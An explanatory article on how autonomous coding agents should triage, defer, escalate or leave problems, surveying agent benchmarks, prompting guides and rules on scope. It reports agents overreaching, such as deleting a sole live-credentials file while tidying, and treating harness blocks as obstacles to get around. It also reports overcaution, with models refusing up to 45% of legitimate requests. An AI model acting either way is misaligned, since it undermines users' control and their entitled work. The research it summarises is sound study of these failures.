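# When an autonomous agent should triage, defer, or leave a problem unfixed

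## What an agent can do when it meets a problem

An autonomous AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a file editor or email. While working on one problem, an agent often finds others that nobody mentioned. It can fix them, pass them to a person, put them off or leave them as they are, and any of these can be a mistake. Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which write and repair software.

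Take a small online shop. Its developer types one line to a coding agent: the invoice importer reads 03/04/2026 as March 4, it should be 3 April, please fix. The agent searches the repository (the folder that holds the shop's code and its history) and finds the faulty line in the date parser. On the way it also finds four other things:

- A test of the shipping-cost code fails, for reasons that have nothing to do with dates.
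- A file of old credentials, which nobody has changed for two years, looks like trash.
- An image library that the shop depends on has a known security hole, and a newer version closes it.
- A near-copy of the date parser sits in the module that produces the monthly reports.

### The options

The agent can fix a find, ask first, hand it over, record it and move on, leave it, or stop work altogether.

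| Find | Fix it now | Ask, or hand it over | Record it, or leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing shipping test | Repair the shipping code, or the test if the test is wrong | Ask whether a colleague is already on it | Mention it in the closing message |
| Old credentials file | Delete it | Ask whether anything still uses it | Note where it is and leave it there |
| Library with a security hole | Install the newer version and rerun the tests | Alert whoever looks after security | Open a ticket for the upgrade |
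| Duplicated parser | Merge the two copies | Ask whether the reports should change too | Note that the second copy exists |

When an agent asks first, it waits for an answer and then acts on it, whereas handing over gives the problem to someone else. Recording a problem means writing it down where someone will look, then going back to the date bug. Unlike the other options, stopping ends the whole task. If the credentials file turned out to hold live payment keys in a public repository, the agent might halt before touching anything else and tell the developer why. The agent could also combine options, for example by correcting the same faulty line in the second parser and opening a ticket about merging the two parsers.

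No single option suits all four problems. A forgotten overnight job may still read the credentials file, and deleting the file is permanent if the repository's history has no copy. The security hole gets more dangerous with time, while the duplicated code may do no harm for years.

Some options may be unavailable because of the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, permissions and standing instructions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are examples. *YUL* (2026), a paper on the security of software dependencies, describes a coding agent as a language model plus a harness that runs it in a loop. The model proposes an action, the harness carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. Users can attach their own commands to fixed points in this loop, and these commands can block an action whatever the model has decided. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026)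 identifies four core elements, which are the loop, the tools, context management and some form of control. Claude Code, for example, asks for confirmation before destructive actions, while Codex CLI has permission modes that set how much the agent may do without approval. An attempt to delete the credentials file might therefore prompt a question in one setup and succeed in another. If nobody is there to answer, an agent that needs to ask first can only record the question or stop.

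For the same reason, a result about "an agent" is always a result about a model and a harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in different harnesses on 242 coding tasks, and success rates shifted by up to 8.4 percentage points.

### Abstaining, deferring, escalating, sorting and refusing

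Abstention, one of several distinct ways an agent can hold back, means making no change because none is needed or warranted. For example, if an agent investigates a failing test of a shipping calculation and finds that the calculation is right and the test just needs a network connection, it abstains by leaving the shipping code alone.

An agent defers when it leaves a decision or a piece of work to someone else or to a later time, and says so. An agent that notices the security hole and finishes without mentioning it has not deferred anything, because the developer still does not know. Escalation is deferral in which the agent immediately hands the matter to a human or a stronger system. Asking about the credentials file is escalation, while filing a ticket about the duplicated parser for someone to read next month is deferral without escalation.

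Triage comes before all this. An agent with limited time, money or attention decides which problems to fix now, which to put off and which to drop. Abstention can rest on a single problem, whereas triage compares problems, so the agent may put off or drop a real, fixable fault because another one matters more.

Refusing a harmful request goes against what the user wants, which none of the other four responses has to do. Suppose the developer asked the agent to use the old credentials to read a former business partner's email. The request is clear and the agent could carry it out, but it should decline because of what the request is for. One way to tell refusal from abstention is to imagine that the user knows everything the agent knows. A developer who learns that the shipping code is correct will normally stop wanting to change it, so abstention serves the developer's own aim. The developer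 who wants the partner's email will probably still want it after hearing the objection. An agent that treats every doubtful find as grounds for refusal will obstruct the user over matters that a short question could settle.

### How tests score a patch

A patch is the set of lines that an agent adds, removes or changes in a codebase's files. A test suite is a collection of tests, each of which runs part of the code and checks that the result is correct. A test for the date bug would input 03/04/2026 and pass only if the code returned 3 April. A pull request is a proposal to merge a patch into a project's main code. The project's maintainers read it and accept it, ask for changes or reject it.

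SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard benchmark for coding agents, works with the first two and leaves out the maintainers. It has 500 tasks, each from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects, paired with the pull request that resolved it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains the scoring. The agent receives the text of the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and never sees the tests. A program then applies the agent's patch and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix, and guard against damage to code that already worked. With R for the old code, X for the patch and R∘X for the code after the patch, the rule is:

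score(X) = 1 if every fail-to-pass and every pass-to-pass test passes on R∘X, and 0 otherwise.

If the shop's date bug were such a task, it might have 2 fail-to-pass tests and 40 pass-to-pass tests. An agent that changes only the faulty line and passes all 42 tests scores 1. An agent that also deletes the credentials file, upgrades the library and merges the parsers scores 1 too, if the 42 tests still pass. An agent that changes the line and writes a careful note about all four finds gets the same score. An agent that asks whether the reports should change too, and waits for an answer it never gets, has an empty patch and scores 0 because the 2 fail-to-pass tests fail. The broken shipping test doesn't affect any agent's score because it failed both before and after the human fix, so it belongs to neither group.

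Some of the missing information, including questions and warnings, is in what Anthropic's guide calls the transcript, the full record of what an agent wrote and did. The guide distinguishes this from the outcome, which is the state of things at the end. The benchmark in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), built to measure restraint, counts an agent as abstaining when its patch is empty apart from changes to comments, documentation and tests. That works for the benchmark's tasks, where the bug is already fixed, but in ordinary work an empty patch could also mean that the agent refused, asked a question that went unanswered, or gave up.

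Human reviewers notice problems that tests miss. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some patches did not solve the problem, some broke other code, and others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The reviewers were also inconsistent with past decisions, accepting only 68% of the human patches that had been merged into the projects. After adjusting for that, METR still found acceptance about 24 percentage points below the test score. The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be smaller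 today.

Sometimes the tests reward going beyond the request. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently. In 18.8% of them, the tests checked for things that the task description did not mention. One task came from a pull request that fixed three faults in one mathematical function. The description covered only one fault but the tests covered all three, so models that correctly followed the description often failed. The share across the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the audit selected tasks that had given a model trouble.

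OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because models had seen some of its solutions in training, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. In 9.4% of all its tasks, engineers decided the main problem was tests so thin that incomplete fixes could pass. Scores like these can hide the fact that an agent did too little, as well as that it did too much.

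### Why the request does not settle the choice

An agent can't just follow requests, because they don't specify what to do about everything. Benchmark tasks are more fully specified than real ones, partly by design. Reviewers for SWE-bench Verified flagged 38.3% of the original tasks they examined as underspecified, and OpenAI removed the seriously unclear ones.

Developers at work write differently. In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 74,998 messages from 11,579 sessions in which developers worked with AI assistants inside their code editors. A third of the messages were 50 characters or shorter. Requests to build something new made up 5.9% of messages, while requests to adjust existing or unfinished code made up 24.8%. Many of the short messages were replies such as "Nope, still gray." that make sense only in context, and opening messages were about twice as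 long as later ones. Most of the projects had a single contributor, so habits at large companies may differ. But Lu and colleagues, who drew partly on a company's internal records, saw the same pattern, with 87.6% of their tasks relying on requirements that the developer added, clarified or revised after the first message. They included only changes of 100 lines or more, and a one-line date fix would need less back-and-forth.

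Haste is only part of the reason. One programmer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) said, "Rarely do I have a complete picture of what I want in my head." Such developers work out what they want by looking at what the agent makes. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tests agents under these conditions. The agent starts from a vague description, and a simulated user reveals more while inspecting the work. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) studied almost 18,000 real sessions with coding agents and found that users pushed back against the agent's output in 45.7% of turns and interrupted it in another 4.5%, while agents rarely stopped to ask.

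So an agent has to work out the intention behind an instruction, and it can get that wrong even when it follows the words. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asked for pagination and wanted numbered pages. The agent built a page that scrolls forever, which is a reasonable reading of the word. Misread intent was a factor in 27% of the breakdowns identified in the study, and in 44% of those cases the developer had left out something important.

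Some developers try to close the gaps with rules. About 6% of the messages in *Programming by Chat* set limits on the assistant or let it use its own judgment, from "if you encounter an error, stop and ask me" to "you decide". Such rules help, and an agent should follow them, but they cannot cover everything. The shop's developer could hardly have written a rule about a credentials file that everyone had forgotten. The agent cannot avoid the choice by working only on the date bug, because once it has seen the security hole, finishing without mentioning it is also a decision, and the developer bears the consequences.

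### Too much and too little

An agent can err by doing too much or too little. It does too much when it takes actions the request did not authorize or makes changes the task did not need. Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 real sessions and found that agents went beyond the stated request in about a tenth of the breakdowns. Gloaguen and colleagues found needless patches in 35 to 65% of tasks where the bug was already fixed. An agent does too little when it leaves out work the request called for, asks questions it could answer by looking at the code, or fails to mention something the user would want to know.

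Complaints reveal unauthorized changes more reliably than they reveal failures to report a problem. Tang and colleagues could count a breakdown only when a developer objected to it. A developer who finds the parsers merged without permission can object the same afternoon, but one who was never warned about the image library doesn't know there is anything to object to.

An agent can make both errors in the same run. One that spends an hour merging the parsers and never mentions the security hole has done too much and too little, and telling it to be more cautious or more thorough would correct only one of the errors.

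## Instructions to finish everything and instructions to do little

A completion mandate is a standing instruction to finish everything and not stop early. Others require an agent to keep its changes small and stay within what the user agreed to. Developers can put either kind into a prompt, the text a model receives along with the user's request. AI companies also train their models to follow written rules. OpenAI has published strong examples of both kinds of instruction.

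### gstack and "Boil the Lake"

One of the bluntest instructions to finish everything comes from gstack, a free set of instruction files by Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator. The files give Claude Code roles such as engineering manager, reviewer and release engineer. Version 0.6.1, dated March 17, 2026, added a principle called "Boil the Lake" to the opening instructions of every workflow.

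In *gstack Builder Ethos*, Tan argues that AI has made the extra effort of doing a job completely almost zero, so an agent should do the complete job whenever that takes only minutes longer than a shortcut. He calls jobs an agent can finish "lakes", such as testing all the code in one module or handling every edge case (an unusual input, like an invoice with no date). "Oceans" are jobs like rewriting a whole system or moving to a new platform over several quarters, which the agent should flag as out of scope. The terms play on "don't boil the ocean", office advice against taking on too much.

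For the shop's date bug, the lake would probably include support for the other date formats in customers' invoices, a clear error message for impossible dates, and tests for all of these. Rewriting the importer would be an ocean. The failing shipping test is harder to classify because it is small enough to be a lake but unrelated to dates, and the difference between a lake and an ocean is only size, which doesn't tell an agent whether a job belongs to the request.

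The September 2026 version, part of Tan's *gstack skill (gstack)*, is renamed "Boil the Ocean" and now excludes only genuinely unrelated work. That would rule out the shipping test but allow large jobs with some connection to dates. Tan also added a rule that overrides all the others, "User Sovereignty", under which AI models recommend and users decide. If two models agree on something that would change the user's stated direction, they must explain their reasons and ask. Tan lists "I'll make the change and tell the user afterward" as a mistake. However, the rule protects directions the user has stated, and the shop's developer hasn't said whether to merge the two date parsers.

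### OpenAI's persistence prompts

OpenAI has recommended prompts that keep agents from giving up early. Its April 2025 prompting guide for GPT-4.1 advised developers to tell an agent to keep going until it had solved the user's problem. OpenAI reported that this reminder and two others, to use tools instead of guessing and to plan before each step, together raised its internal score on SWE-bench Verified by close to 20%. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the persistence reminder alone. The benchmark also favors persistence, since its scoring gives no credit for asking a question. For GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI offered a prompt that told the agent not to hand a task back because of uncertainty, but to choose the most reasonable assumption, carry on, and write down what it had assumed.

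OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) went further. OpenAI had noticed that GPT-5.1 sometimes ended long tasks before fully solving the problem, so the guide suggested telling the model to "be extremely biased for action". Under this prompt, an agent given a somewhat ambiguous instruction should assume that it may make the change. If the user asks whether to do something and the agent thinks the answer is yes, it should also do it. For example, a developer who asks "should we upgrade the image library?" could return to find that the agent has already upgraded it.

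Elsewhere in the same guide, finishing has a less strict meaning. OpenAI recommends that an agent keep a to-do list on larger tasks and end its turn with nothing on the list still pending. Canceled or deferred items don't count as pending, provided the agent briefly gives a reason. So an agent that had planned to merge the shop's parsers could finish properly without merging them.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the current guidance, keeps the instruction to finish and adds limits. An agent should take the next step instead of proposing it, but only if the step is "within task scope" and authorized. It should state any assumptions it makes. It should stop to ask if the scope changes significantly, something concrete blocks it, the user has a decision to make, or the next action is irreversible or destructive. Where the application allows, it can also ask a question and continue with whatever does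 not depend on the answer.

These prompts correct the habits of particular models. OpenAI warns that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, much as it warned that GPT-5.1 could stop too soon. A developer who reuses a prompt written for a hesitant model could push a newer, more eager one into needless work.

### The argument for finishing everything

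An agent that has just fixed the date parser probably knows that code better than anyone at the shop will next month. It has read the parser, found the code that uses it and worked out how to run the tests. Handling invoices with no date might take it another minute. If it leaves that for later, somebody has to notice the problem, describe it and start a new session, in which an agent reads the same files again. Quite possibly nobody will notice until an invoice with no date stops a month-end import. Tan similarly wants agents to stop putting off tests to a later pull request, because tests now take so little effort to write.

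The argument rests on four premises:

1. Extra work is cheap for an agent.
2. The cost of the extra work falls on the machine, not on people.
3. Leaving work out is costly.
4. The user wants the extra work.

When an agent is writing code, extra work usually takes little time. Tan estimates that AI cuts a day of test writing, or two days of boilerplate (routine, repetitive code), to 15 minutes. He cites no measurements, and his arithmetic is loose. Going from an eight-hour day to 15 minutes is 32 times faster, but his table gives about 50. Even a tenfold speedup, though, would make most small additions quick. He estimates much smaller speedups for work that takes judgment, about 5 times for design and 3 times for research, where a day's work still takes three hours. Deciding which edge cases matter to an online shop is partly a matter of judgment.

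The extra work may not fall only on the machine. Tan compares a full solution of about 150 lines with one of about 80 lines that covers 90% of the need. He always prefers the longer one, because an AI writes the other 70 lines in seconds. But if a person reviews the code before it goes live, at 300 lines an hour, those lines take 14 minutes to read. Tan also describes one person, working part-time with AI, producing more than 10,000 usable lines a day, which would take the same reviewer over 33 hours to read.

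Defenders of the principle can reply that nobody has to read every line. Tests can check what the code does, and a second AI model can review a patch and flag the parts that need human attention. gstack includes a review step and can get a second opinion from OpenAI's Codex. If these tools left only a fifth of the 70 lines for a person to read, the reading time would fall to 2.8 minutes.

That reply is a good one for code that tests can check well, but it is weaker for qualities that tests miss, such as those that led METR's maintainers to reject patches that had passed. Human attention seems to be scarce at gstack too. Tan's rules require outside contributors to include in each pull request the commands they ran, the real output, and a screenshot to confirm that a human opened it. The maintainers close requests that lack this proof, however clean the code looks.

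Whether 14 minutes of reading is worth it depends on what an omission costs. Let t be the extra review time, L the time lost if the missing part causes trouble, and p the chance that it does. If the extra lines would prevent the trouble, they pay for themselves when

p × L > t, or p > t/L.

Tan estimates that a bug fix and its test take a human team four hours, or 15 minutes with AI. The table uses both figures for L, and adds a ten-hour figure for a failure that also affects customers.

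| Time lost if the omission causes trouble (L) | Chance needed if a person reads all 70 lines | Chance needed if a person reads a fifth of them |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 93% | 19% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 1.2% |
| 10 hours | 2.3% | 0.5% |

Cheap AI labor therefore both strengthens and weakens the argument. If an agent can repair a fault in 15 minutes whenever it turns up, little is lost by waiting, and the longer version is hard to justify unless trouble is almost certain or review is mostly automatic. The argument is much stronger for faults that do damage before anyone repairs them, such as a shipping calculation that undercharges a thousand customers. The formula leaves out the work of maintaining 70 more lines for years and the chance that those lines contain bugs of their own.

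Users often want more than they ask for. A developer who reports that a program misread one date surely wants it to read every other date in that format correctly too. But some extra work helps no one, such as the patches that Gloaguen and colleagues saw agents write for bugs that were already fixed. Other extra work would usually be useful but is unwelcome at the time, perhaps because a colleague is halfway through the same change.

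Tan's essay on the principle, *Boil the Ocean*, published on Garry's List, does little to show that users want the extra work. He grants that the old advice against boiling the ocean "prevents scope creep", the gradual growth of a job beyond what anyone agreed to, but he proposes to retire it because AI makes far bigger ambitions realistic, such as fusion energy. A founder can choose such ambitions for a company, but that doesn't mean an agent should choose them for a founder who asked for a date fix. Tan also appeals to the Jevons paradox, the observation that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal, because coal had become so useful. If the same happens with code, people will have much more of it to review.

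### Written rules on scope and side effects

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, which gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's system-level rules rank second, followed by developers' instructions, users' instructions, and guidelines that context alone is enough to set aside.

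The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* contains two root rules about working autonomously. The first, "Act within an agreed-upon scope of autonomy", requires the agent and user to agree on which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as spending money or accessing data), and when the agent must pause for approval. A product's design can set the scope, as when a user turns on automatic code changes in an editor. The agent can also propose one, as a consulting firm would. In OpenAI's example of a business trip to London, the agent lists the flights, the hotel nights, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour time limit, and gets the user's approval before booking anything.

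Once the user and the agent have agreed on a scope, the agent must stay within it. OpenAI wrote that "no exceptions apply", even where an action outside the scope looks good for the user. An agent that could do much better with a wider scope should tell the user and ask for one. Every scope also needs a time limit, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new one. But OpenAI warned against scopes so narrow that the agent has to confirm trivial steps, because users would get into the habit of approving everything.

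The other root rule, "Control and communicate side effects", covers what an agent does inside its scope. The agent should "minimize side effects", especially irreversible ones, and "narrowly tailor actions to meet the established objective". OpenAI counts sending emails, deleting files and expanding permissions as side effects, and notes that even generating text can use up the user's time and money. In OpenAI's example, a user asks an agent to delete old promotional emails, and a good agent offers to archive them instead so that the user can get them back.

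Under a separate passage of the 2025 text, an agent should think about what the user wants in the long run but "never overstep" by pursuing goals that the instructions neither state nor logically imply. For example, it may suggest ways to settle a dispute with a colleague but must not message the colleague on its own initiative.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. It explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found that the rule on side effects had moved from root level to user level, where users and developers can explicitly override it. He was sad to see the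 change, but also relayed the opinion of Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no practical difference given what users could already do. That is plausible, since the 2025 text already let the user and the agent agree on acceptable side effects.

OpenAI kept one part of the old rule at root level. An agent should treat its side effects as real even if the task looks like a test or simulation, unless it is explicitly told otherwise. OpenAI also added a note that bars an agent from getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or acting indirectly.

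Claude's constitution, Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec, similarly lists staying within what one has been asked and authorized to do as a standard of good professional work. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic acknowledges that waiting for a human can waste a lot of time on a long task, so it asks Claude to look for ways to keep working, such as making choices that are easy to reverse, and to be most willing to pause just before a destructive action. Anthropic's August 2025 framework for agents describes how an agent can start reasonably but go too far. In its example, a user asks an agent to organize some files, and the agent deletes what it takes for duplicates and rebuilds the folders.

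When Claude can't finish a task by legitimate means, Anthropic wants it to report that it sees no way to do the task as specified instead of subverting a safeguard. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

Rules of this kind are often called "minimal footprint" rules. The idea has a clear forerunner in computer security, the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers. The principle is that a program should have only the permissions its job requires, and OpenAI compares its scope rule to it. Least privilege limits what a program is able to do, while a footprint rule also limits what an agent does with the permissions it has. The shop's agent, for example, needs permission to edit files to fix the date bug,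 and the same permission would let it merge the parsers.

### Where the instructions conflict

Finishing everything the user asked for is different from fixing everything the agent finds, and keeping the two separate resolves many apparent conflicts between the instructions. An agent asked to make an importer read 03/04/2026 as 3 April follows OpenAI's persistence prompts if it works until the importer does so and runs the tests to make sure. It also follows the scope rules if it doesn't fix a problem it notices in a credentials file but mentions it at the end. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user asks the agent to fix a memory leak, and the agent repairs the faulty function and reports the change without asking any questions.

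gstack also leaves room for restraint. Tan offers one command that finds bugs and fixes them, and another that only reports them. A further command confines the agent's edits to a single folder. After three failed attempts, or when the agent can't verify the scope of a job, it should escalate. During automatic reviews of a plan, gstack approves additions that take less than a day of the agent's time and stay within the code that the plan affects. It puts other additions on a list for later, and the user gets to approve the plan at the end.

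Tan and OpenAI disagree about tests. Tan calls them "the cheapest lake to boil" and wants full coverage of a module. OpenAI's current sample prompt for coding tells the agent to "Skip new tests unless requested", with exceptions for tests that the project requires and tests that would catch a specific fault the existing ones would miss. Agents following either approach would probably write a test for 03/04/2026, but only Tan's would go on to test the rest of the date module.

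The instructions also conflict on how an agent should treat a user's question. Under the GPT-5.1 prompt, an agent that thinks the image library needs an upgrade should treat "should we upgrade it?" as permission. Tan's rule on user sovereignty requires the agent to get the user's answer before changing the user's stated direction, and OpenAI's 2025 scope rule requires the same before an upgrade outside the agreed scope. OpenAI published the GPT-5.1 prompt on November 13, 2025, 17 days after the version of the Model Spec that contains the scope rule.

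In principle, the order of authority settles such cases. A developer's prompt ranked below the 2025 root rules, so the agent should have followed the rules when they conflicted. Since the revision, a developer can override the principle on side effects, but only explicitly. For example, "delete any file you don't need" plainly permits deletion. "Persist until the task is done" is hard to read as an override because it contains nothing about side effects.

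The conflict is sharpest when the only remaining way to finish the task is forbidden. Suppose the date fix is ready but the harness blocks the command that would install it. The current GPT-6.2 guidance lets an agent stop when something concrete blocks it, which fits Microsoft's rule. If a prompt only demands completion, the agent may treat the block as another technical problem to solve. AI companies have reported this kind of behavior in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models.

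It is harder to decide whether to fix the second date parser. If it has the same fault, the monthly reports are wrong too, and Tan prefers one repair in shared code to several separate ones. But the developer mentioned only the invoice importer, and someone may have adjusted the reports by hand to compensate, in which case correcting the parser would make them wrong again. An agent told either to finish the task or to stay within its scope would still have to work out whether the developer's one-line request covers the reports.

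## Actions the request did not authorize

An agent overreaches when it pursues the user's goal by taking an action outside the scope of the request, meaning one that the request does not authorize either explicitly or by fair implication. If the shop's agent deletes the old credentials file while fixing the date bug, it overreaches even if the file was trash, because the developer never asked for a cleanup.

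### An exact definition

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, call such behavior overeager and define it with a formula. In slightly simplified notation, an operation op is overeager if

op ∉ A ∧ (write(op) ≠ ∅ ∨ read(op) ∩ R ≠ ∅).

A is the set of actions that the prompt authorizes, explicitly or implicitly. write(op) is everything the operation changes, such as files, running programs, network connections or version history. read(op) is everything it reads, and R is a list of sensitive places, such as access keys and command histories, that the researchers draw up in advance. An operation is overreach if it is unauthorized and either changes something or reads something sensitive. Merely planning an unauthorized action is not overreach.

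| Action during the date fix | Authorized? | Changes something or reads sensitive data? | Overreach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the faulty line in the importer | Yes, explicitly | Yes | No |
| Run the date tests, which write temporary files | Yes, by implication | Yes | No |
| Skim the shipping code | No | No | No |
| Open the old credentials file | No | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the old credentials file | No | Yes | Yes |
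| Correct the second date parser | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Open a ticket about the image library | Depends on the shop's habits | Yes | Depends |

Opening the credentials file is overreach even though it changes nothing. So the agent may be unable to tell whether the file is trash without overreaching, but it can still report the file's name and age. Filing a ticket can also be overreach, because it writes to a system other people use, but the agent needs no extra authority to mention the problem in its closing message.

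The formula doesn't specify what belongs in A, and most hard cases depend on that. An action is fairly implied if nobody could sensibly do the job without it, like running the tests, or if being asked about it would puzzle the developer. Fixing the same bug in the second parser is a borderline case. The importer works without that fix, but the developer might well wonder why the agent didn't make it.

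Under the formula, an action's size and benefit also make no difference. If nobody authorized it, deleting a stray log file is overreach, and so is deleting a live database or upgrading the image library, even though the upgrade closes a security hole.

### Tempting coding agents to overreach

Authority is harder to judge when the user did ask for a cleanup. In one scenario by Qu and colleagues, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk and two belong to the project. The fifth, named .env.old, looks obsolete but is the only copy of the credentials for the live system. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, deleted all five files. Three of the four harnesses in the study destroyed .env.old, and a run that did so could still count as a success because the junk was gone.

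The full benchmark has 500 scenarios covering 24 kinds of overreach. Each scenario contains traps, which are automatic checks on the record of a run. A trap fires if the agent takes a specific forbidden action, such as deleting .env.old, and a run counts as overeager if at least one trap fires. The record includes the agent's commands, its use of built-in tools such as the file editor, and copies of the folder from before and after the run.

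A trap that fires on every agent, or on none, says nothing about caution. The researchers therefore wrote three scripts for each scenario, one cautious, one moderate and one aggressive, and compared the sets of traps T that the scripts set off. They accepted a scenario only if

T(cautious) ⊆ T(moderate) ⊆ T(aggressive), with T(cautious) ≠ T(aggressive).

In one cleanup scenario, the cautious script deletes temporary files and sets off no traps. The moderate script also deletes an old database script and sets off one trap, and the aggressive script deletes two whole folders and sets off two. It must also be possible to finish the task in every scenario without setting off a trap. The researchers rejected only five of 505 candidate scenarios, all as duplicates, so the scripts confirmed that the scenarios worked but didn't eliminate any.

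They then ran about 7,500 tests with four harnesses (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands) and six models, in 15 combinations. Agents overreached in 10.8% of runs on average. That figure is probably somewhat high. Two people reviewed 50 of the runs and judged 15 and 19 of them overeager, while the traps had flagged 25. The traps flagged every run that both reviewers judged overeager, but about a quarter of the flags were false.

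Agents can overreach much less often when they are told their limits. In a pilot set of 76 scenarios, Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code with two versions of each prompt, identical except that one included a block stating what the user had consented to. Removing the block raised the share of scenarios in which Claude Code overreached from zero to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6. The researchers concluded that a benchmark that spells out the limits mostly tests whether an agent can match its actions to a list, while users need it to work out the limits for itself.

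The effect was much smaller in the full benchmark, where the style of the prompt, the number of files and other features also varied. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overreached in 14.4% of the scenarios that stated no limits, only 2.6 percentage points more than in scenarios with explicit limits, and chance could easily explain the gap. The pilot results were also unstable. With another model, MiniMax-M2.7, two versions of the pilot gave overreach rates of 21.1% and 6.6% for prompts without the block. Stating the limits takes little effort and probably helps, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to prevent overreach.

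### Overreach in everyday tasks

Agents also overreach when they handle email, shopping or medical records. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks in ten areas of work and private life, from 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In one of these cases, a user let an agent consult a forum about a coding error, and the agent used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

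Each task comes with an instruction, criteria for finishing it, and a list of actions that the instruction does not authorize. Nothing blocks those actions, but the agent can always finish without them. A simulated user answers the agent's questions. The overreach rate is the share of runs in which the agent takes at least one action on the list.

The researchers ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses. Of the 6,864 runs, 19.2% included overreach. The lowest rate for any combination was 10.5%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3. Overreach was about as common in completed runs, at 19.1%. Extra reasoning made almost no difference overall, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

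In 87 pairs of matched tasks, agents overreached more often under innocent pressure (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). Innocent pressures include a vague instruction, an approved route that takes more steps than a shortcut, and an eye-catching problem near the task but outside it. The shop's failing test and forgotten credentials file are examples of the last.

Zhang and colleagues argue that overreach erodes the user's control and trust even when it does no damage, and that the user may have to answer for what the agent did. Agents also don't seem to limit their overreach to harmless cases. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the unauthorized action would directly cause harm, agents took the action in 17.9% of runs when it would and 20.8% when it would not, a difference small enough to be chance. An agent that archives a few unimportant emails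 without permission may therefore be nearly as ready to take an unauthorized action that does harm, even if the user is happy to have the emails archived.

Even with a written list, judgments about what a request covers can differ. A human reviewer and the AI judge agreed on 97 of 100 runs. In one of the other three, the user asked the agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, and it also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The reviewer considered the extra details unauthorized, while the AI judge classified them as harmless context.

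The researchers designed every task to tempt the agent, so the 19.2% rate does not predict what would happen in ordinary use. The runs were also limited to five minutes and 35 turns, and only overreach on a task's list was counted. Agents that consulted the user before finishing had a lower rate (14.0% against 21.6%), but this doesn't prove that asking was the cause. *DelegationBench* (2026) points out that AuthorizationBench measures only overreach, so needless questions don't lower an agent's score.

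Newer models still take actions they aren't authorized to take, and some also refuse requests they are authorized to carry out. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests workplace agents on pairs of situations, only one of which gives the agent the authority to go ahead. The best model handled both correctly in 59.8% of pairs. Two configurations of Google's Gemini 4 opened protected records too early in about a third of the unauthorized situations. Two configurations of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 rarely did that, but they refused between 31.8% and 45.2% of legitimate requests.

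Across all the models, 78.3% of the violations were premature reads, which a test that looked only for changes would miss. On 12 tasks, the researchers told four models which checks to make, but not whether the checks would pass. The share of pairs each model handled correctly rose from between 30.6% and 86.1% to at least 97.2%. The models could apply a rule about authority when told it was relevant, but they often acted without looking for one.

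### Model or harness

In the study by Qu and colleagues, the harness affected the rate of unauthorized actions more than the model did. Across the three models that all four harnesses could run, rates ranged from 5.4% to 27.7% in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which mostly let the agent proceed, and from 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. OpenHands also completed the largest share of tasks, 74.8%, so asking first doesn't seem to have reduced the amount of work it finished.

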